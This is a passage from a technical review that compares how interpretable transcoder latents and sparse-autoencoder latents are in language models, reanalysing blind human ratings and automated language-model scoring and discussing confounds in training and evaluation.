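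Both sets of human judgements covered only SAE latents. They support using language models to rank the latents of an SAE, but they don't establish that the models are equally accurate on transcoder latents. For instance, if transcoder latents depended more on distant context, a judge reading 32 tokens could underrate them.

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did. A year later, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that explanations by Llama 3.1 70B and by a person scored nearly the same on detection and fuzzing, but the person's scored higher on simulation (0.36 against 0.29).

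### How sampling changes a score

An explainer that sees only a latent's strongest activations tends to describe it too narrowly. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to an explanation that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.93. The difference was smaller across several hundred latents, with median fuzzing scores of 0.73 for the strongest examples and 0.77 for examples from all strength levels. For some latents, the strongest examples led to a better explanation. An explainer shown one latent's strongest examples correctly described food and leftovers (0.89), but with examples from the whole range it gave a vague explanation about prepositions and articles (0.54).

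The Buffy latent also shows that a high score doesn't prove a latent is monosemantic. An explanation can list several unrelated meanings, and the scorer will recognise all of them. The sort evaluation is less likely to give such a latent a high score if its reference examples are the strongest activations and its test passages come from the whole activation range. Shabalin and Piotrowski used this test in their comparison of neurons with transcoder latents.

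Paulo and Belrose tried a variant of intruder detection in which the latent fires in all five passages, but more weakly or strongly in one. If each latent stood for a single concept that was either present or absent, a judge should find the odd one out only as often as chance, or 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth. So the meaning of many latents shifts with activation strength, and a score from the strongest passages describes only part of what a latent does.

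The choice of silent passages matters just as much. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of tokens, so a random silent passage usually has nothing in common with the firing ones. In the "stop" example, random passages would rarely include a bus stop, so the overly broad explanation would score a perfect 1. EleutherAI suggested using harder silent passages, on which latents with similar decoder vectors fire. This could unfairly favour transcoders. If they do split latents by cause, latents with similar decoder vectors will often have different triggers, and the passages will be easy to tell apart. Choosing the similar latents by when they fire instead would avoid this.

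Scores fall when a weaker language model writes the explanations or judges them. Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version in either role lowered median fuzzing scores from 0.76 to 0.70. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how such choices affect individual latents by rescoring the same SAE latents in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B after changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents, for Pythia and then Apertus. A value of 1 means that every latent kept its score, and values near 0 mean that the scores were mostly noise.

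| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Source of the text | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 |

Fuzzing's poor results are hard to reconcile with its good agreement with people. The discrepancy may be partly because the studies computed fuzzing differently. Van der Ben and colleagues scored predictions token by token.

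Average scores are much more reliable than individual scores. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. In the Gemma SAE that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scored, the middle half of latents had detection scores between 0.63 and 0.85. With that much spread, the mean of 500 latents has a standard error of less than 0.01. If an SAE and a transcoder are scored by the same procedure and their means differ by several points, the choice of latents probably doesn't explain the difference. Comparing means from different papers is much riskier, because Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choices in the table together caused more variation than the differences between three types of SAE, though they tested no transcoders.

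Latents that fire too rarely are not scored. In the 131,000-latent SAE, an average of 30% of latents per layer fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text. On text closer to the training data, this fell to 15%. Van der Ben and colleagues excluded 51% of their Apertus latents by requiring exactly ten activating examples. If a dictionary's rare latents are its least interpretable, an average over the remaining latents can overstate its interpretability. Latents that fire very often are difficult to score because few passages lack them. If a latent fires on 10% of tokens, and each token is independent of the others, only about 3% of 32-token passages will not activate it, and those passages will be unrepresentative of the text.

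### Recognising a latent and knowing what it does

A high score shows that a judge can recognise the latent's firing pattern when firing and silent passages are about equally common, which they are not in ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires in one passage in a thousand, and its explanation catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925, but the latent actually fires in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found a milder version of this problem in GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, precision was only 0.64. Paulo and Belrose also report mostly negative results from an earlier attempt to run a model with its latent activations replaced by a language model's predictions of them.

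These scores also don't measure how a latent affects the model's output. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but it has no simple trigger and scored only 0.6 on detection. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues devised intervention scoring for cases like this. They boost the latent while the model generates text, then measure how much more likely a scorer finds the explanation given that text than given text generated without the boost. Latents can be compared fairly only if the interventions are equally strong, because a large enough boost makes almost any latent's effect obvious. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some of the latents whose triggers are hardest to explain may have the clearest effects on output.

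In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked 90 residual SAEs by their automated interpretability scores and by how well their latents could steer a model towards a concept. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better roughly 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they kept only the latents with the largest effect on the model's next-token predictions.

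Ameisen and colleagues distinguish a latent's interpretability from whether the network uses what the latent represents. They test for use by suppressing latents inside the model and checking whether later activations change as their transcoders predict. Detection, fuzzing, simulation and the tests based on examples do not intervene in the model's computation, so a latent for a memorised licence notice could pass all of them whether or not the network uses it.

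## Blind ratings by people

Two small studies have had people rate transcoder latents and SAE latents without knowing which was which. Dunefsky and colleagues ran the first in 2024, and Ye, Suzuki and colleagues reported the second in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The two studies used different SAEs for the comparison.

### Fifty latents of each kind

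Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an MLP-input SAE, both trained at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. For each latent, they had already collected the passages of web text that activated it most. They shuffled the 100 latents, read each one's passages, and recorded whether they could see a pattern. They didn't look up which latents came from the transcoder and which from the SAE until they had judged all 100.

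| Judgement | Transcoder | MLP-input SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

So they found 82% of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 76% of the SAE's. The standard error of that 6-point difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.081

The approximate 95% interval for the transcoder's true advantage runs from −10 to +22 points, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 16 points, on either side of the observed 6-point difference. The counts of uninterpretable latents, 1 against 4, look more uneven, but if both dictionaries had the same rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur 36% of the time.

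Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that transcoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents, which seems right. They also take the result to suggest that transcoders carry no penalty. This slightly overstates what 100 latents can show, because the interval includes a transcoder that is 10 points worse. The study was also too small to reliably detect a modest advantage. If the true rates were 82% and 76%, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference about one time in nine. Finding it four times out of five would require about 720 latents of each kind.

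Dunefsky and colleagues compared the transcoder with an SAE trained on MLP inputs, so both encoders receive the same vector and the main intended difference between the two dictionaries is the training target. If predicting the MLP's output made latents much easier to interpret, raters should have clearly favored the transcoder's latents.

### Latents that ignore context

Dunefsky and colleagues also judged 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder latents and 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE latents to be "context-free", meaning that the latent seemed to fire on a single token regardless of the tokens around it. For example, a latent that fires on "May" in both "May 1945" and "May I come in?" is context-free, but one that fires on "May" only when it is a month is not. They report these counts in the caption of their results table but don't discuss them in the surrounding text.

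Raters applied this label to 15% of the interpretable transcoder latents and 42% of the interpretable SAE latents, a difference of 27 points (approximate 95% interval 8 to 47; Fisher's exact test, p = 0.011). As a share of all 50 latents of each type, the figures are 12% and 32% (p = 0.03). This is much stronger evidence of a difference than the main ratings provide, but it should be discounted somewhat because it is one of several comparisons a reader could pick from the same table. The description of the blinding also mentions only the main judgement, so it is unclear whether the raters knew the sources when they applied this label.

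If the difference is real, it can't come from the encoders' input, which is the same for both. The training target is the more obvious candidate, though some setting that differed between the two dictionaries, such as L0, could also be the cause. In Pythia, each MLP's input is the residual stream as it enters the layer, so an MLP-input SAE is close to a residual SAE, and the residual stream holds a lot of information about the current token. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared the activations at the end of 38,000 prompts with the activations a model produces for one token on its own. The two were very similar at every layer of every model tested, and the prompt's own last token was often among the closest matches. In one set of residual SAEs, 76% of the latents at layer 8 could be activated by a lone token.

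Identifying the token therefore removes much of an SAE's error, but it helps a transcoder only if this MLP's output depends on the token's identity. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) offers another explanation for token-like latents. It argues that SAEs favour surface features because they learn to reproduce each token's activation separately. But a transcoder's loss also treats each token separately, so this doesn't explain why the two should differ.

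The context-free latents are not necessarily a fault in the SAE, because if an activation contains the token's identity, a latent for that token describes the activation correctly. But latents for information that the layer 15 MLP doesn't use are a distraction for someone studying what that MLP does.

Context-free latents may have inflated the SAE's score in the main ratings, because a latent that always fires on one word is about the easiest kind to call interpretable. Without them, 35 of the remaining 44 transcoder latents were interpretable (80%), against 22 of the remaining 34 SAE latents (65%). The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so it is only weak evidence that transcoder latents are more interpretable. A larger study could test this by asking raters to label single-token latents separately from the start.

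### A second comparison, with a different SAE

Ye and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an MLP's own neurons are as readable as learned latents, so they had no obvious stake in whether transcoders beat SAEs. They used a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, both from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries. Each had about 16,000 latents. The transcoder's L0 was 89, and they chose an SAE with an L0 near 100.

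One author rated 50 random units from each of four sources, in shuffled order and without seeing the sources, based on the ten passages that most activated each unit. The rater called a unit superficial if it fired on a shallow pattern such as a particular word, punctuation or digits, and conceptual if it fired on something higher-level that spanned several tokens, such as a topic or a sentiment.

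| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| MLP-output SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| MLP neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| MLP neurons, ten most active per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |

The rater could make sense of 27 transcoder latents (54%) and 15 SAE latents (30%). The 24-point difference has an approximate 95% interval of 5 to 43 points and a p-value of about 0.03, so the transcoder's latents seem to have been more readable than this SAE's. But ten of the transcoder's twelve extra readable latents were superficial. The rater found 11 readable conceptual latents in the transcoder and 9 in the SAE, which is not a detectable difference. Ye and colleagues stress this similarity when they describe the methods as comparable.

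The superficial counts here, 16 for the transcoder and 6 for the SAE, reverse the context-free counts from 2024, which were 6 for the transcoder and 16 for the SAE. The labels overlap but aren't the same, since a latent that fires on any digit is superficial but responds to more than one token. The position of the SAE may matter more. An MLP-output SAE doesn't have to reproduce the token's starting vector, so training puts less pressure on it to learn latents for specific tokens. It would also have to infer the token from the MLP's output, while a transcoder can get it from the MLP's input. This would explain why the transcoder had fewer token-like latents than the MLP-input SAE in 2024 and more than the MLP-output SAE here. But the explanation is a guess made after the fact, and the studies also differ in model, layer and rater.

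Together, the main ratings put the transcoder roughly level with an MLP-input SAE and ahead of an MLP-output SAE. This is what we would expect if transcoder latents are clearer because their encoder reads the MLP's input, but the 2024 study is too small to rule out that the transcoder is better than both SAEs. A proper test would have the same people rate all three dictionaries from one layer, and nobody appears to have done this.

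Ye and colleagues also tested whether a rater who had practised on labelled examples could guess which of four sources a unit came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The rater correctly identified about 86% of the ordinary neurons, but only 18% of the transcoder latents and 13% of the SAE latents. The neurons were recognisable by the size and variability of their activations. These results support the blinding, since a rater who can't recognise transcoder latents can't favour them. They are weaker evidence that the two kinds of latent are alike, because nearly three times as many latents were rated superficial in the transcoder as in the SAE.

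### Who rates, and what they see

Apart from these two studies, no later work seems to have asked people to rate both kinds of latent. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder latents with neurons, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. *DifFRACT*, a study of an image generator, had people blindly label pictures made with and without an intervention on the transcoder, so their answers concern how latents affect an image, not how easy the latents are to interpret.

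*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports human ratings of a transcoder in a model of gene activity. Of 20 random latents, 7 fired consistently on tokens from a specific gene or gene family. One of the 13 failures fired on the token "OL" in the gene names GOLGA4, GOLGA8A and GOLPH3. In a language model, Dunefsky and colleagues would probably have counted a latent like that as interpretable, because they accepted latents that fired on a single recurring token. The 35% pass rate therefore can't be compared with their 82% or with Ye and colleagues' 54%. Comparisons between dictionaries are not very informative unless the same people rated them under the same rules.

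In both blind comparisons the raters were authors, and neither study reports how well raters agreed on the same latents. Hiding the source prevents open favouritism, but researchers who have read thousands of latents may see patterns that other people would miss, or be quicker to accept a vague one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which studied SAE latents and neurons in image models, instead used 16 students with no specialist knowledge of interpretability as raters, to reduce bias from the authors. The students answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" for each latent, and each spent about two hours on the task.

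Each comparison of a transcoder with an SAE also covers one layer of one model, with one trained dictionary of each kind. The intervals above account for chance in which latents the raters drew, but not in which layer or training run the researchers picked. Interpretability can vary greatly with depth. In *DifFRACT*, nearly every text latent displayed from an early layer had an identifiable meaning, while most of those from a late layer fired on control tokens such as the one that marks the end of the prompt. The researchers had selected these latents for sharp, reasonably frequent activations, so they are not a representative sample, but the difference shows how misleading a single layer could be.

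*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a better design, though it compared two kinds of SAE and no transcoders. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B. Every rater saw latents of both kinds from each combination of layer and position in the model, in random order and without knowing which kind each was. This spreads the sample over many dictionaries and keeps a strict rater from lowering the scores of only one method. The samples are still small, however. With 96 latents of each kind, as in the Gemma-7B part, and pass rates like those Dunefsky and colleagues found, the margin of error on the difference in pass rates would still be about 11 percentage points.

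Raters in both blind comparisons saw only the passages that activated each latent most. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a reasonable but imperfect proxy for interpretability. Paulo and Belrose found that people recognise SAE latents more easily at their strongest activations than at weaker ones, so both sets of ratings are probably too high. The context-free label has the same weakness, because a latent whose strongest examples all contain one word may also activate more weakly on related words.

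A study large enough to confirm or rule out a 6-point gap would not take very many hours. The 16 students in the vision study worked about 32 hours in total. At 80 seconds per latent, that is enough time to rate 720 latents of each kind once. The latents could come from several layers, with passages drawn from the whole range of activation strengths. Having two people rate every latent, to measure how often they agree, would double the hours.

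## Automated scores on language models

The strongest claim for transcoders rests on automated scoring. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained MLP-output SAEs and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and had a language model score the latents. They concluded that transcoder latents are significantly more interpretable than SAE latents. They scored plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M, so the effect of the skip path can be isolated only on that model.

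Each dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens in batches of 64 sequences of 2,049 tokens, or about 61,000 steps. The text for the two Pythia models was the beginning of the Pile, Pythia's own training corpus, and for the other two models it was web text from RedPajama v2. All the dictionaries used TopK, with k at 32, 64 or 128, and the training loss was the squared error against the MLP's output. Llama 3.1 70B then explained about 500 latents from each dictionary and judged the explanations. The comparison matches the text, the amount of training, the sparsity method and L0, so it is better controlled than the 2024 human study, though it uses a different SAE.

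### The transcoder and the skip path

These are the mean scores on Pythia-160M at k = 32, in percent. Chance is 50 in both columns.

| Dictionary | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-output SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 |
| Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 |

Replacing the SAE with a plain transcoder adds 10.8 points on fuzzing and 8.5 on detection. Adding the skip path gains another 1.0 point on fuzzing and 2.2 on detection. The plain transcoder therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the total gain on fuzzing and four fifths on detection.

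If scores vary from latent to latent as much as they did in the Gemma SAE that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scored, the difference between two means of 500 latents has a margin of error of about 2 points. The plain transcoder's lead is at least four times that. It also exceeds the 6-point drop in an SAE's median fuzzing score when an 8B model replaced the 70B one as explainer or judge. The skip path's gain is within the margin of error on fuzzing and about equal to it on detection. The margin of error doesn't cover variation between training runs, but that variation alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 10 points.

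Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose concluded that the skip connection lowers reconstruction error without changing interpretability. If so, the linear part of the MLP's computation is not why the other latents were hard to interpret, at least in this model.

For Pythia-410M, Llama and Gemma, any gap between an SAE and a skip transcoder combines the effects of switching to a transcoder and adding a skip path. The skip path matters little in Pythia-160M, but this may not hold for Llama and Gemma, because a linear path may capture a different share of the computation in their gated MLPs. Scoring plain transcoders on those two models as well would show whether it does.

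### Which difference produced the lead

This comparison used an MLP-output SAE, so either argument for transcoders could explain their 10-point lead. Learning the MLP's computation may yield better latents, or the MLP's input may be a better place to detect concepts than its output.

Scoring an MLP-input SAE by the same procedure would help show whether the transcoder's higher score comes from its objective or from its use of the MLP's input. A fuzzing score of about 85 would leave little for the objective to explain, while a score near 75 would suggest that the objective is important. The blind ratings suggest that the input is the explanation, but the samples were small. Encoder quality also complicates the comparison, since O'Neill and colleagues raised an SAE's score a great deal just by strengthening its encoder.

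The result is therefore good evidence that someone choosing between an MLP-output SAE and a transcoder for a model like Pythia-160M should expect more readable latents from the transcoder, but it is much weaker evidence about why they are more readable.

### Weaker activations

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose also found that explanations of SAE latents become less accurate as the latents fire more weakly. Explanations of transcoder latents stay accurate down to weaker activations, which the researchers interpret as a sign that transcoder latents are more monosemantic.

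This reading has some merit. The explainer's input included passages from all ten strength levels, so its explanation could have covered the weak activations as well as the strong ones. If the explanation still fails on the weak ones, they probably don't share a simple pattern with the rest.

But the finding isn't independent of the higher average scores. As an invented example, two latents for Polish surnames have the same explanation. The judge recognises 90% of the first latent's firing passages at every strength. For the second, it recognises 90% in the top seven tenths of the range and 30% in the bottom three, where the latent fires on miscellaneous text, which gives 72% overall. If the judge also correctly rejects 90% of silent passages for both, the detection scores are 90 and 81. That 9-point gap is about as large as the real one in the table, and it comes entirely from weak activations.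 A person shown only the strongest passages would rate the two latents equally.

Data on SAEs alone also support this. In the 2026 version of their study of tests without explanations, Paulo and Belrose grouped 105 SAE latents by how well judges could pick out an intruding passage. Accuracy for the best group stayed above 75% even on weak activations, while accuracy for the other groups fell more sharply. Some of this difference follows from the grouping itself, because a latent can't have a very high average accuracy if judges do very poorly on its weak activations. A dictionary with more high-scoring latents will therefore tend to show a smaller drop in accuracy on weak activations, whatever made those latents score well.

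A curve can also be flat when the latents are not monosemantic, for instance when an explanation lists several unrelated meanings or when a latent detects a single token with several meanings.

A falling curve also doesn't always mean that a latent represents several concepts. Suppose an SAE latent represents one concept, but its encoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction of an unrelated one. When the unrelated concept is present with strength 5, the latent receives an input of 1. It may then fire weakly, unless its bias cancels the input or TopK drops it in favour of stronger latents. These weak activations will be hard for a judge to interpret, even though the problem is the encoder's imperfect detection of a single concept. If a transcoder has less of this interference because it reads the MLP's input, its curve will be flatter even if its concepts are no purer. "Weak"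 is also relative, since the lowest tenth is calculated from each latent's own activations, and dictionaries with the same k can distribute their activations over latents quite differently.

A variant of intruder detection that Paulo and Belrose ran on SAE latents would address the question more directly. In this variant, the odd passage differs from the others only in activation strength. If transcoder latents are more monosemantic, a judge should find the odd passage less often for them than for the latents of a matched SAE. However, a judge would also find the odd passage for a latent with a single meaning if that meaning comes in degrees, such as how formal a text is.

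The score also depends on which passage is the intruder. When Paulo and Belrose put one strong passage among four weak ones, Llama 3.1 70B found it only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is likely because the weak passages vary, so the strong one is the clearest example of the latent's meaning and the judge picks one of the others as the intruder.

### A near tie on Gemma 2 2B

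Ye and colleagues got a different result when they ran the automated interpretability test from SAEBench, a public set of benchmarks for SAEs, on the transcoder and MLP-output SAE from their blind ratings. Both were from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to predict which of 14 passages made the latent fire.

| Source | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.790 |
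| MLP-output SAE | 0.782 |
| MLP neurons, ten most active per token | 0.772 |
| MLP neurons, all | 0.710 |
| Randomly initialised MLP | 0.679 |

The transcoder leads by 0.8 points (0.008), compared with 8.5 points on detection for Pythia-160M. Ye and colleagues give both scores a range of about ±0.27. They describe such ranges as two standard errors, but this one looks more like the spread between individual latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran SAEBench's test five times with different random seeds on another Gemma dictionary of the same width, using 1,000 latents each time, and the mean score had a standard deviation of 0.003. If both scores are that noisy, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so a lead of 0.008 is near the limit of what the test can detect. The lead is also small in practical terms. Counting only the ten most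 active neurons on each token, instead of all of them, raised the neurons' score by nearly eight times as much.

This test is scored on a different scale from the one Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used. As Ye and colleagues describe it, a latent fires in exactly two of the 14 passages. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 12 of them, or 86%, which is better than any score in the table. Accuracy here mostly measures how well an explanation keeps the judge from flagging passages where the latent doesn't fire, and recognising the two where it does affects the score very little.

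SAEBench's test could shrink a real transcoder lead considerably if the lead comes from firing passages, which make up only a seventh of that test but half of the detection test. If the transcoder's 8.5-point lead on detection came entirely from firing passages that the judge missed for the SAE, the judge would have to recognise 17 percentage points more of them. The same improvement would raise SAEBench accuracy by 2.4 points. If the improvement came entirely from silent passages instead, SAEBench accuracy would rise by about 14.6 points. The result for weak activations suggests that much of the transcoder's advantage is in recognising firing passages. However, even 2.4 points is three times the difference that Ye and colleagues found.

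Differences between the dictionaries may explain some of the remaining difference between the results. Both dictionaries here come from Gemma Scope and use JumpReLU instead of TopK. The transcoder reproduced somewhat less of its target than the SAE did, and according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the Gemma Scope release reported that its transcoders were strictly worse than its MLP-output SAEs at six layers of this model. On Pythia-160M, one team trained both kinds of dictionary with the same recipe. The near tie therefore does not refute the earlier result, but it shows that transcoders may not keep a large lead when the dictionaries, the model and the test all change.

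The near tie is also hard to reconcile with the blind ratings of the same two dictionaries, in which a person could make sense of nearly twice as many transcoder latents as SAE latents. Most of the extra latents fired on shallow patterns, which should be easy for GPT-4o to describe, so they should raise the transcoder's score. The difference in the human ratings may have been exaggerated by chance, since its margin of error was wide. GPT-4o may also have found loose descriptions for many latents that the rater had dismissed, and loose descriptions can score well when most passages where a latent is inactive have nothing to do with it. A randomly initialised MLP, whose neurons have learned nothing, scores 0.679, only about 10 points below the SAE, which makes this second explanation plausible.

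### Cross-layer transcoders and neurons

In Ameisen and colleagues' sort and contrastive tests, cross-layer transcoders scored higher than per-layer transcoders on every measure, and both scored well above the model's neurons. The comparison did not include SAEs.

Strong activations of a neuron are easier to interpret than weak ones, so researchers can make neurons look as readable as they like by ignoring everything below a high enough threshold. But the remaining activations then reproduce less of what the MLP does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tried a range of thresholds and compared the transcoders with the best trade-off the neurons could reach. At a suitable threshold, the neurons matched the interpretability scores of the smallest dictionaries.

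Ye and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. The ten most active neurons per token scored 0.772, close to the SAE's score, but reproduced only 16% of the variation in the MLP's output. All the neurons together reproduce the output perfectly but scored 0.710. An interpretability score on its own can therefore be misleading, because one dictionary may score higher than another by leaving out activity that is hard to interpret.

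The comparison between the two kinds of transcoder may help explain why transcoder latents might be clearer. Both kinds read the residual stream at a single layer, but most cross-layer latents help predict the outputs of several MLPs instead of one. Because the input is the same kind, the higher score for cross-layer latents suggests that the prediction target can affect readability by itself. The comparison with MLP-output SAEs can't isolate this kind of effect.

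However, the cross-layer version also has more weights. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a latent in a cross-layer transcoder has between 1 and 17 decoder vectors, and 9 on average. With the encoder vector, that makes an average of 10 vectors per latent, compared with 2 in a per-layer transcoder, or five times as many for the same number of latents. The cross-layer version also has fewer redundant latents. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder represented them all with latents in layer 1. Either difference could improve the scores even if the training target doesn't make each latent's meaning clearer. Merging repeated latents can also hide steps that the model really takes.

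Ameisen and colleagues also found that cross-layer transcoders became more interpretable as they grew from 300,000 total latents to 10 million in the 18-layer model and 30 million in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained larger dictionaries for longer, so the improvement reflects both size and training. When an SAE from one group is compared with a transcoder from another, differences in width or training length could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the method.

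SAE latents also score higher than neurons, so this result does not distinguish transcoders from SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, Claude 3 Opus explained latents from residual SAEs and predicted their activations on new text. The SAE latents scored significantly higher than randomly chosen MLP neurons. They also scored higher on specificity, which measures how closely the text matches the proposed meaning when the latent or neuron fires. The researchers also examined 50 randomly chosen latents and 50 randomly chosen neurons themselves, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

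*Circuit Insights* (2025) cites the work on skip transcoders and on cross-layer transcoders together as showing that transcoders match or exceed the interpretability of SAEs. The skip-transcoder work supports this for SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The cross-layer scores aren't direct evidence for it, because they compare transcoders only with each other and with neurons.

These results also don't establish how transcoders compare with residual SAEs. The two methods' margins over neurons can't reliably be compared, because the studies used different models, judges and tests, and the neurons' score depends heavily on which activations are counted. A direct comparison would need a transcoder and a residual SAE from the same layer, scored by the same judge on the same text. *DifFRACT* doesn't provide this comparison, because its SAEs are also MLP-output SAEs, and it compares them with transcoders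 on sparsity and fidelity.

### Whether the scores mean the same thing for both kinds

All of these comparisons rely on a judge's score tracking readability equally well for SAEs and transcoders. There is some evidence that the scores track readability for SAE latents. In the 2026 version of their study, Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents that people judged from 56 to 105. The correlation with human intruder accuracy was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. The transcoder's lead on Pythia-160M is larger on fuzzing, which tracks human judgement more closely.

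For transcoder latents, they report only the correlations between the automated tests. The table shows these for three sets of latents, with a language model as the judge in the intruder test.

| Latents | Fuzzing and intruder | Detection and intruder | Fuzzing and detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-output SAEs, SmolLM2 135M (105 latents) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Residual SAE, Gemma 2 9B (50 latents) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
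| Skip transcoder, Pythia-160M (230 latents) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The skip transcoder has the lowest correlation in every column, but it isn't far below the SmolLM2 SAEs, and with samples this small the difference could be chance. Correlations also shrink when scores are close together, as they would be if most of the transcoder's latents were good. So there is no sign that the tests fail on transcoders. The tests could still agree with one another but share a weakness, such as their reliance on short passages, and only human judgements of transcoder latents would reveal that.

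A newer test from Paulo and Belrose uses an embedding model to measure how similar a latent's passages are. Scores from the small model they first used agreed poorly with human results. They replaced it with a larger one and trained it on passages from about 300 skip-transcoder latents, all of which had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Its scores then had a correlation of 0.78 with human accuracy on SAE latents, slightly above fuzzing's. It also costs much less to run than a large language model, which makes it attractive for scoring whole dictionaries. But because it was trained on transcoder latents, it might favour them in a comparison with SAEs. Training it on equal numbers of latents from both kinds would remove that worry.

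## Whether the compared dictionaries were equally well trained

Poor training can muddle a dictionary's latents. If the SAEs in these comparisons had a poor learning rate or stopped training too early, that may be why the transcoders' latents were more interpretable, rather than the transcoders' different target. Training does seem to affect interpretability, since Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders scored higher when they were larger and trained for longer.

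Researchers usually check whether dictionaries are equally well trained by comparing their fidelity, measured by variance explained or the increase in the model's loss. But a poor fit could either raise or lower an interpretability score. Half-learned latents may be hard to interpret, while a dictionary that reproduces only the easiest part of an activation may seem very interpretable, as MLP neurons do when researchers ignore their weak activations.

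### Settings tuned on one method

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with MLP-output SAEs at one layer each of GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using 3.2 million tokens of web text. On all three models, the transcoders' curves of loss against L0 were as good as or better than the SAEs', and the gap seemed to widen with model size. That trend is based on few data points, because they trained 14 dictionaries for GPT2-small but only 6 for Pythia-1.4B, counting both methods.

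The researchers chose the learning rate for both methods by searching on transcoders alone. They also made about 200 training runs to tune a separate set of GPT2-small transcoders, and describe no similar effort for SAEs. They acknowledge that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings. A run on Pythia-1.4B took about 3.5 hours on one GPU, so trying five learning rates at each of three values of λ would have taken about 52 hours.

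Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Gemma Scope*. They trained plain transcoders for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B almost exactly as they had trained their MLP-output SAEs, with JumpReLU and the same learning rate. The two differences were that they didn't initialize the transcoder's encoder as the transpose of its decoder and didn't subtract the decoder's bias from the input. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than the SAEs did.

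Each method did better when trained with settings chosen for it, a learning rate for transcoders and a training recipe for SAEs. The simplest explanation is that each method does best with its own settings, but Lieberum and colleagues list others: transcoders may cope less well with larger models or gated MLPs, JumpReLU may help SAEs more, or one of the two implementations may contain a mistake. They also point out that the 2024 study used a low learning rate and none of the usual methods for preventing dead latents, so its SAEs were not typical of SAE research at the time.

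### Fit and interpretability scores

The automated scores from Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose are the strongest evidence for transcoders, so the quality of their SAEs matters most. That quality looks poor on Gemma 2 2B, where the SAEs explained only 17 to 22% of the variance in the MLP's output at the four layers tested, while skip transcoders explained 67 to 82%. An SAE's input is the same vector it has to reproduce, so this looks more like a training problem than a limit of SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs for the same model performed about as well as transcoders.

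The table sets the fit of each dictionary, averaged over the tested layers, beside the skip transcoder's lead in interpretability at k = 32.

| Model | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, skip transcoder | Lead on fuzzing | Lead on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 85% | 90% | 11.8 points | 10.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70% | 82% | 8.5 points | 7.7 points |
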